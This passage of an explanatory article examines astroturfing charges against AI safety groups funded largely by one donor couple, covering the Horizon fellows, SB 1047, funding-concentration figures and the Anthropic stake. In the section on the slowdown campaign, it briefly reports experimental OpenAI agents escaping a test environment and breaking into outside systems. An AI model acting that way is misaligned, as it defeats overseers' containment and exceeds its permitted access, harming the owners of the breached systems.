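# Astroturfing accusations against advocacy coalitions built by a single funder

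## What astroturfing means and how one funder can build a coalition

Astroturfing means hiding who organises or pays for a campaign so that it looks like spontaneous public support. The name plays on grassroots politics, in which ordinary people organise around something they already care about, and on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Companies, unions, political parties and lobbyists have all faced the accusation. Opponents also make it against single-funder coalitions, which are sets of advocacy groups that get most of their money from one donor or a few allied donors, even when the groups publish the donor's name. The word fits less well when the funding is disclosed, but the critics are right that one person's fortune is funding many of the groups that speak up.

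AI safety groups are the current example. These organisations research or campaign on severe risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. Their largest source of grants has been one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Critics say the couple bought the appearance of a movement. The groups reply that their funding is public and their concern is sincere. Much of the dispute arises because people use "astroturfing" to mean several different complaints.

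### Where the word came from

Most sources credit the political use of the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. In August 1985 the Washington Post reported his reaction to a large pile of cards and letters at his office. "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf," Bentsen said, and he called it "generated mail".

Sources differ on which industry generated the letters, but for 1985 the evidence favors insurance. Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* reprints the newspaper's text, which attributes the letters to opponents of "the insurance provisions". That fits the insurers' campaign at the time to protect the tax breaks on employee benefits. According to Time's *Peddling Influence*, they ran television spots, rallied their agents with a twelve-minute film called *The Worst Little Horror Story in Taxes*, and sent Congress 7 million preprinted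 cards. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) instead connect the remark to a tax on alcohol in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, a review of the research on astroturfing, though they are not sure the story is accurate. The alcohol version probably comes from April 1986, when Bentsen used the same joke about newspaper coupons that the Distilled Spirits Council had printed against higher liquor taxes.

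Mail that a lobby generates can still express the senders' own opinions. Bentsen's office received 190 of the liquor coupons, and the senders had altered a third of them to say that they supported the tax increase.

Astroturfing was practiced before the term existed. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* reports that Richard Nixon had campaign staff send him fake telegrams of support. It also warns that astroturf lobbying is harder to distinguish from real grassroots lobbying than people think.

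### Four questions inside one word

Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies paid political mobilisation, has defined astroturfing in two slightly different ways. In UCLA's *Dr. Edward Walker Talks “Astroturfing” and the Rise of Misinformation Campaigns* (2021), he describes it as stirring up mass participation while keeping the person or organisation sponsoring it at a distance. In a 2015 newspaper article about the taxi company Uber, he described it as participation that looks grassroots but isn't, "because it's been orchestrated to benefit a well-heeled patron".

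He was writing about Uber's campaign against the New York mayor's plan to cap the number of hired cars. Uber added a feature to its app that sent riders to a petition against the plan, and the mayor and city council got 17,000 emails. Everybody could see that Uber was behind the campaign because it ran inside the company's app. The campaign is hard to call astroturfing under the 2021 definition but comes very close under the 2015 one.

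Researchers don't agree on a definition either. Alloing and colleagues found 2,120 articles that mention astroturfing, but only 41 had the word in the title and dealt solely with it, and even those define it in many different ways. They propose judging the sponsor and the public separately, by whether the sponsor is open about its role (sincerity) and whether the citizens who speak up are real citizens acting together (authenticity). On this view, an organisation that poses as a private individual is astroturfing even if its message is true, while a politician who publishes a lie under his own name is not.

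That split helps, but a group can have an open sponsor and real supporters and still be a donor's instrument. Four questions cover the ground better:

- Is the sponsor hidden?
- Who makes the decisions: the donor, the staff, or the members?
- Is there an independent constituency, meaning supporters who have their own reasons to care and would act without the funder's money?
- Would the group survive losing its donor?

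A hypothetical port city is considering a tax on cruise ships. A cruise line secretly sets up Neighbours for a Working Harbour, and a public relations firm writes the group's letters. The Harbour Policy Institute publishes studies against the tax, and its website states that a retired shipowner pays 90 per cent of its costs. The Dockside Residents' League, which wants the tax, has 4,000 members who pay dues and elect a committee. One foundation openly supplies 60 per cent of the League's budget.

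| | Neighbours for a Working Harbour | Harbour Policy Institute | Dockside Residents' League |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sponsor hidden? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides? | The cruise line | The director and board, who know what the shipowner likes | A committee that members elect |
| Is there an independent constituency? | Hardly any | No, and it claims none | Yes, 4,000 members |
| Would it survive losing its donor? | No | Probably not | Yes, with far fewer staff |

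Only Neighbours for a Working Harbour is astroturf. It is also a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent but that an undisclosed sponsor created or runs. The ethics code of the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA), the American professional body, directs members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent. It lists letter-writing campaigns to legislators on behalf of undisclosed interests as an example of improper conduct. PRSA's *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups* (2004) is devoted to groups with undisclosed sponsors.

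The Institute would probably close without its shipowner's money, and it has no public following, but it has deceived nobody. A councillor can judge its study by reading it. A critic of the League could instead complain that the foundation's money makes 4,000 people sound like 40,000.

So a critic who shows that either group would shrink without its donor has shown that the group depends on that donor. This is worth knowing, but it isn't evidence that the group hides its funding, and it doesn't mean the League's members are fake. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat a donor's name on a website as a complete answer, because a group can disclose its donor and still leave unclear who makes its decisions.

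### Why sponsored campaigns fail

In the United States, firms can pay consultants to hide their sponsorship. Walker (2014), in *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing*, reports that nearly 40 per cent of the Fortune 500 appear on the client list of at least one consultant who mobilises the public for pay. He explains that policymakers expect a company's managers and shareholders to defend its interests, so they discount what those people say. They listen more closely when a church leader or a group for low-income families makes the same point. Consultants therefore look for unexpected allies.

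Walker's example is Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax and stood to lose business if the government began preparing simple tax returns. Intuit and associated industry groups used consultants to recruit religious leaders and officials of the civil rights organisation NAACP, who argued that the change could hurt disadvantaged people. The investigative news site ProPublica then exposed the arrangement.

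Walker thinks this is how such campaigns typically end. The most deceptive ones often backfire because journalists and rival advocates find the sponsor. The publisher's summary of his book, *Grassroots for Hire*, likewise calls unethical astroturf strategies "often ineffective". The ally's apparent independence gave the message its value, and exposure destroys that appearance. Walker says campaigns also fail when sponsors neglect to find partners with an independent interest in the issue. People who care for their own reasons can carry on after an embarrassing news story, while hired or borrowed supporters tend to leave. His cautionary example is Working Families for Wal-Mart, which was not fully open about the retailer's backing.

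Walker (2014) argues in *Participatory and policy impacts* that sponsorship alone doesn't make a campaign fail, because paid campaigns depend on much the same things as citizens' campaigns: resources, alliances with political elites, and a well-framed message.

Deception may fail less often than the known cases suggest, because a front that nobody uncovers leaves no scandal to study. Walker surveyed and interviewed the consultants, which helps, but they were reporting on their own success. Intuit's embarrassment in 2014 also did not bring in return-free filing, and a decade later most Americans were still preparing their own returns or paying somebody to do it. Exposure hurt the messengers, but it is much less clear whether it hurt the company's position in Congress.

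A coalition that is open about its donor is in little danger of sudden exposure. The rest of Walker's account still applies, and under it the main question is whether the coalition has an independent constituency.

### How one funder builds a coalition

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, created the foundation Good Ventures to give away most of their fortune. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, grew out of their work with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's staff study causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. Both organizations have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

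People worried about AI before Open Philanthropy funded work on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, began working on extinction risk in 2005 with money from a handful of private donors, and in 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how Open Philanthropy started an AI risk programme in 2016 and quickly became the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023.

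A funder in that position usually begins with seed grants, paying people to start organisations if a subject has few. AI safety had no established degrees or credentials, so grantmakers had to back individuals and teams without the usual signs of credibility. Choosing which founders and approaches get a start gives the funder a great deal of power that is easy to overlook.

New organisations need staff, so the funder next pays for fellowships and training. SERI MATS, a programme that Campos and Schiff mention, pairs candidates with experienced mentors for six months. People who come through such programmes go on to run projects and hire others, and a common outlook can spread without anyone giving instructions. Grants to universities and independent researchers add papers and conferences that advocates can cite. A funder can also pay for journalism, through reporting fellowships or grants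 to publications, which makes the research more likely to reach people who would never read the papers.

Some of the money goes through intermediaries. The donor gives a large sum to a smaller grantmaker, which picks the final recipients. Donors have good reasons to do this, since a smaller grantmaker can move faster and brings in other people's judgement. But a group may then name the intermediary as its funder even though its money originally came from the same donor as the rest of the coalition's.

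Lobbying and elections require separate bodies, because American tax and election law treats them differently:

- A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and which may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates.
- A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation that may lobby without limit and do some election work, so long as this is not its main activity, and it generally need not name its donors in public.
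- A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and it must report its donors.

A coalition can contain all of these, with disclosure varying from one part to the next. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report may show only the 501(c)(4)'s name.

A congressional aide might hear about a proposed AI rule from a think tank, find a university paper that supports it, read a sympathetic article, and hear from a colleague on a policy fellowship that it is sensible. If one donor paid for all four, the aide has less independent confirmation than four separate sources would provide, even if every grant was public and everyone involved was sincere. How much less depends on whether the funder changed what these people think or found people who already thought it. Campos and Schiff write that the money let Open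 Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", and a funder can do that just by choosing whom to fund.

### Counting the funders

Donor concentration, meaning how much of a coalition's money comes from its largest donors, can be put in a single number. Write each funder's share of the budget as a fraction, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the total:

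effective number of funders = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A group's effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share. The result is 1 if one donor pays for everything and 5 if five donors pay equal amounts. If three funders give 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the squares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.66. One divided by 0.66 is about 1.5, so the group is much closer to having one funder than three.

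Squaring makes the largest donor dominate the result. Suppose the 80 per cent donor stays and 10,000 members contribute the other 20 per cent in equal parts. The members' squared shares add almost nothing, so the total is still about 0.64 and the effective number is 1.56. The group with two other institutional donors has almost the same effective number, though most people would say that 10,000 paying members make a very different organisation. The number measures where the money comes from and is close to useless as a measure of popular support.

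A table of funding shares also can't show whether a group would survive losing its donor, since that depends on who else might step in. A similar question arose over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Critics in the AI safety field said the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Others replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere.

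Intermediaries can make the figure badly wrong. Suppose a group gets 40 per cent of its budget from one donor, 20 per cent from each of two regranting funds, and 20 per cent from an unrelated foundation. The formula gives about 3.6. If the donor also supplies all the money in both funds, the true shares are 80 and 20 per cent, and the figure falls to about 1.5.

The formula also treats donors as independent, which they may not be. It counts three donors who give equal amounts as three, even if they belong to the same movement, read the same research and take advice from the same few people. A group with three such donors would be somewhat safer than one with a single patron, because the others might carry on if one lost interest. But if one donor disliked a proposal, the other two would probably not fund it either.

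## The case that a few donors manufactured AI safety advocacy

Critics have been assembling this case since 2023, mostly from grant records, tax returns and staff biographies. They began with fellowships in Congress, and by 2026 some of them were describing a $43 billion political machine. They make four separate charges, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

- Hidden sponsorship: donors keep their names away from the people and groups they pay for.
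- Top-down creation: the groups exist because a few donors wanted them to, and hardly anyone would be campaigning without the money.
- Service to AI companies: the rules that the groups ask for would protect the leading developers from smaller competitors. This would be regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by a regulated company or group for its own benefit.
- Conflict of interest: the largest donor held shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, while funding advice on how governments should regulate companies like it.

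### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries, which a 1970 federal law allows. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

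Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, Politico wrote, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows.

Much of this was already public. Horizon's website showed where fellows worked, and Politico learned of the OpenAI job from a biography there. Open Philanthropy's web page about the fellowship mentioned "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks. The missing information was mostly about money. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first $3 million, and said the number was "in flux". Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it now operated independently, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

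GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile of the foundation's giving based on tax records, lists $11.84 million to Horizon for general support in a single year, apparently the year ending June 2023. So by the time Politico asked, Horizon had probably received several times the $3 million in the article.

Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's own page.

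David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Open Philanthropy's funding of congressional fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the donor. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly arm's-length foundation. This is the strongest version of the hidden-sponsorship charge because it doesn't require anyone to have lied. Horizon was not a front group, since anyone who looked it up could find Open Philanthropy, but people who met a "Horizon fellow" in a senator's office had little reason to check.

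The nearest thing to concealment in the article involves RAND, a large think tank. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to members of another donor's network, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND replied that the plan was not yet final and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. People often keep drafts private, but they rarely share them with that many congressional staff first.

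Licensing also led critics to say that the network served AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench the only companies that could cope with it. Personal ties between the funder and AI companies made this look worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had also gone to work there.

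Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would put costs on OpenAI and Anthropic that smaller firms would escape. The two companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", so it can hardly have been a favour that both companies had asked for. Politico did establish that the people funding the advice had ties to the people it concerned, as investors, colleagues and, in one case, a spouse.

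In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another report on the same network, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers complained that the concentration of funded staff in Congress and the agencies was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. One interviewee called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

### Weiss-Blatt's maps and the fight over SB 1047

Politico had described a network in one city, but Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, tried to map the whole field. From 2023 she documented hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction risk from AI. She argues that this number is misleading because much of the money comes from a few donors in effective altruism. Besides Moskovitz, she names the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency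 exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, quotes her conclusion that this "inflated ecosystem" is not "a grassroots movement" but "a top down one."

One of her early summaries totaled $500 million and another $883 million. In a post preserved in the link collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that both had left out $665 million from the Future of Life Institute, and that the correct figures were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Nearly all of that $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Buterin in 2021. That gift could more than double the smaller estimate, which supports her point that few people pay for the field. It also means that Open Philanthropy was not the only possible patron.

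Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* dates effective altruism's turn towards AI safety to 2016. As Open Philanthropy took up the cause that year, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, declared extinction risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. Ambitious graduates could then get advice to enter the field and a grant to work in it from the same small movement. "Top-down" is an accurate description of Horizon, but the cause itself was older than Open Philanthropy's money, so it is fairer to say that donors turned a small existing cause into a large professional one than that they created it.

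In 2024 the argument turned to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's official sponsors, and Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million in late 2022, so opponents could present the bill as the project of one billionaire's network. They also pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety testing and might gain customers from the law. Hendrycks gave up his shares. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

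SB 1047 counts against the claim that safety groups work for the AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic offered only qualified support after asking for amendments.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, backed the accusation as a White House official. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported his first version, from October 2025, in which he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

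In November, citing Weiss-Blatt's research, he described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in which effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on turning the public against AI. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, he pointed to polling in which Americans were far less hopeful about AI than Chinese respondents. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them.

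Sacks claimed more than Weiss-Blatt's maps could support. She had counted money going to organisations, and a list of grants can't show how that money affected public opinion. Much of it paid for technical research, which wasn't aimed at the public.

His two accusations also don't easily fit together. In October he said a company was frightening people to get rules that suited it, and in November he said donors were frightening people because of their philosophy. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic links the two, and critics emphasized it much more during 2026.

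### Think tanks, newsrooms and the slowdown campaign

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces one path from donor to policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan then helped design restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had been an investor since 2021, urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz had complained to federal agencies that fellows under such arrangements might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

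CSET clearly depended on one donor, and that dependence lasted. GrantExec lists 262 grants by Good Ventures in a single year, the largest of which was $17.89 million to CSET. Together with the Horizon grant and $10.5 million for RAND, it made up about 13 per cent of the foundation's giving that year.

The claim that CSET served Anthropic is much weaker. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET, for $55 million, before CSET opened in 2019, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary while he was in government, but the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The Examiner concedes that the ties don't prove CSET's donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

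Journalism raises a different problem, because readers expect a reporter to have no patron. The Tarbell Center pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at established newsrooms, and Coefficient Giving is among its funders. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a partisan newsletter, lists fellows placed for up to two years at NBC News, Bloomberg, The Guardian, TIME and the Los Angeles Times, among others. Crozier (2026) made a related complaint that September in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

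Readers who see only a byline are unlikely to find out who pays the reporter's salary, so critics have a fair complaint if the newsroom doesn't disclose it. Critics also say that the money buys alarming coverage. To show that, they would have to compare the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same beat, not just count fellowships. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups have also backed videos by social media influencers. If viewers can't tell who backed a video, it comes closer to astroturfing than anything a think tank publishes under its own name.

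The most ambitious version of the charge is about the campaign to slow AI development. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Members of Congress introduced two bills in response on 23 July. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an October investigation in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, puts the number of signatories at 1,300 and calls the campaign premeditated.

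The letter credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organisational support. Wang traces both to effective altruism. Guidelight's Page Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, used to be a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, among its supporters. Wang could have added Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

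Some of these links are solid, but others add little to the case. Wang mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund closed in 2022 and Hedley didn't join Longview until 2024. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, worked at an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, though the founder is better known for championing technological progress. Adler also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Anthropic through another group, but his donation reflects which candidates he likes and isn't evidence of who funds Guidelight.

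The organisers gathered more than a thousand signatures in a week, so they may well have prepared, as most campaigns do. Critics would do better to ask whether the signatories meant what they signed. The signatories were employees asking the government to slow down their own industry, some of them just before public share offerings that stood to make them rich.

The same dispute arose over the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the message set off discussion across the industry about the speed of AI's growth. Wang lists the resignation among the events that effective altruists managed to "instrumentalize", which accuses them of exploiting it but not of arranging it. Advocates surely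 did use it, as advocates for any cause use a whistleblower. To argue that the resignation was manufactured, a critic would need evidence that someone funded or scripted it.

Coxon's message also attacked two of the big companies by name, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction warnings serve those companies. The same month, Ahmed (2026) argued in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* that AI firms invoke unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. A critic could reply that even hostile warnings help the big firms if they lead to rules that only big firms can afford to follow. But then praise for Anthropic and attacks on Anthropic would both count as evidence for the charge, and it would be hard to say what could count as evidence against it.

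### Adding up the money

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put total funding for the field at $2.879 billion, divided among five funders. Coefficient Giving's figure includes roughly $1 billion of projected grants for 2026, which the last column of the table therefore excludes.

| Funder | $ million | Share | Share without projected grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2,034 | 71% | 55% |
| Future of Life Institute network | 486.2 | 17% | 26% |
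| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 216 | 8% | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 112.4 | 4% | 6% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 30 | 1% | 2% |

The effective number of funders is about 1.9 with the projected grants and about 2.6 without them. Coefficient had probably made some of those grants by October, so the right figure is between the two.

On either count, one couple's money makes up more than half of the total, and this is the best-supported part of the critics' case. The figures leave out governments, small donors and the companies' own safety teams, and including them would raise the effective number of funders. But most of the five funders have close ties to effective altruism, so the number overstates their independence from one another. The total covers both research and advocacy, so finding out who pays for lobbying would require a separate count.

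*The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, gives a far bigger figure. It describes a network of effective altruist donors and people at Anthropic who fund "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors". The $43 billion combines $5.9 billion that the donors have already spent with $37.8 billion that they have pledged, so about 86 per cent of it has not been given yet. The executive summary links the pledged money largely to Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares.

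The $5.9 billion isn't specific to AI either, and the summary has no separate figure for AI. About two thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is Coefficient Giving's grants for every cause, including malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and scientific research. The network's political donations, more than $611 million, went almost entirely to Democrats. The report lists Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Reed Hastings of Netflix among the network's donors, and both were giving to Democrats long before AI was an issue.

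As a rough check, Weiss-Blatt's full tally of $2.879 billion would be less than 7 per cent of Bull Moose's total, or about 4 per cent without its projected grants. Some of the pledged billions will surely go to AI safety, but nobody can say how much. The New York Post nevertheless presented the $5.9 billion as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune". The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's account "deceptive even for them".

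### The Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and served as a non-voting observer on its board. In 2023 he told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropic work. The Washington Examiner reports that he moved the stake to his charity in 2025, when it had reportedly grown to about $500 million.

The stake is probably worth far more now. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Huamani puts its market value after the first day at $1.75 trillion. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025. If the $500 million estimate used that valuation, the stake was about 0.8 per cent of the company, which would be worth $14 billion at the new market value. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic has issued new shares since March 2025 and the charity may have sold some of its own. Even so,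 the stake could plausibly be worth more than the $7.94 billion in total assets that Good Ventures held in June 2024.

Critics usually assume that Good Ventures holds the shares. That is reasonable, but the tax returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* can't confirm it because the latest covers the year to June 2024, and the couple transferred the shares in early 2025. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report in which Levine, speaking for the couple, confirmed that a nonprofit had received the stake but declined to name it. Of everything in the critics' case, this is the plainest gap in disclosure today, and Levine could close it by naming the nonprofit.

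The transfer means Moskovitz and Tuna will not personally profit from selling the shares, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If the nonprofit pays for AI safety grants, the budget for those grants rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, and the people who award them have a reason to treat Anthropic leniently. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight made a similar objection to the Horizon fellows in 2023, saying congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

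Moskovitz's public statements have not favoured Anthropic. As its shares went on sale, he told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." A slowdown for everyone could suit a company already near the front, but investors who care only about the share price don't usually respond to a listing by calling for the company to slow down.

Tallinn has a similar conflict of interest. He led the same 2021 investment in Anthropic and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. The blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* concedes that the ratings have not simply been favorable, but it compares the arrangement to an early investor in a drug company funding the institute that evaluates the drug. More of these conflicts are likely, because much future AI safety money will probably come from people who made their fortunes at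 the companies that safety groups want to restrain. Pirate Wires (2026) estimated that the AI companies' stock market listings could free well over $100 billion in shares that their owners have pledged to philanthropy.

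## The case that funded advocacy can be sincere and representative

Defenders of AI safety groups start from the fact that somebody has to pay for organising. If most lasting citizens' groups had a patron, finding one behind an AI safety group reveals little about whether its supporters are sincere. Sociologists developed this argument, which they called resource mobilisation theory, in the 1970s to explain the protest movements of the 1960s.

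### Why movements have patrons

Most American sociologists had explained movements by grievances: people suffer, come to share a belief about the cause, and act. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, cited several studies that found little or no link between how deprived people felt and whether they protested. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to support a movement. In their account, the missing element is organisation, which takes money and labour.

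A cause can have wide support but little money, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson described. Cleaner air benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to get it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Those who suffer most also tend to have the least to spare. Much of the money therefore comes from "conscience constituents", who support a cause without standing to gain directly from it, as white northern liberals did in the civil rights movement. If such people are rich, an organiser has good reason to start a group that appeals to them.

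AI safety donors have an unusual personal stake in their cause, since human extinction would kill them too. But Olson's collective action problem still applies. Nearly everyone would gain from preventing extinction, so hardly anyone has a selfish reason to pay for it.

The campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, shows that a top-down campaign can reflect a real need. The American Medical Association had claimed that older people weren't complaining about their medical care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, then organised them to support a bill already before Congress. The unions started the campaign, but McCarthy and Zald write that the elderly "no doubt" needed the money.

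In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), the political scientist Jack Walker (not Edward Walker, who studies paid mobilisation) surveyed national membership associations to measure how common patrons are. He got 564 usable replies. Of the citizen groups, which anyone can join whatever their job, 89 per cent had received outside money to get started, compared with 34 per cent of groups from the profit-making sector. Most groups from the civil rights and peace movements that found no adequate patron had disappeared.

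If every front group has an outside sponsor and 89 per cent of genuine citizen groups had one at the start, then learning that a group began with outside money multiplies the odds that it is a front by 1/0.89, or about 1.12. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the group was a front should raise that estimate to 11 per cent.

A group's collapse after its patron leaves is also poor evidence that the group was fake. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical campus group, had real student support, with more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but grants from the United Auto Workers were its main income. Jack Walker reports that its staff and central organisation collapsed almost as soon as the union stopped paying.

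Jack Walker's survey had no data on groups that folded before 1980, so the share of all citizen groups that began with a patron was probably below 89 per cent. Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, asked founders instead, and found that a large number of groups could not trace their origins to a patron. The founders and their friends had done most of the work of starting these groups, often in response to a particular event.

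A group can also have a patron without depending on it for most of its income. In 1980 the average citizen group in Jack Walker's survey got 47 per cent of its revenue from dues, publications and conferences, 17 per cent from individual gifts and 13 per cent from foundations. Georgetown's CSET got almost all of its funding from Open Philanthropy in its early years. Walker left out university research centres, so his survey is not evidence that dependence on this scale is normal.

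The theory is incomplete, as its founders said. McCarthy and Zald based it mostly on left-wing American organisations. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, an annotated reading list, calls some of their hypotheses "clearly wrong" and others "quite useful". The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* distinguishes a version of the theory that stresses elite sponsors from one in which the grassroots supply the critical resources, and AI safety looks much more like the first.

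McCarthy and Zald also wrote that organisers may define, create and manipulate grievances. This is awkward for the defence, because David Sacks accuses the AI safety donors of roughly that. The theory explains why a sincere movement would need rich backers, but it can't show that any particular movement is sincere.

### Whether the belief is true and the speaker sincere

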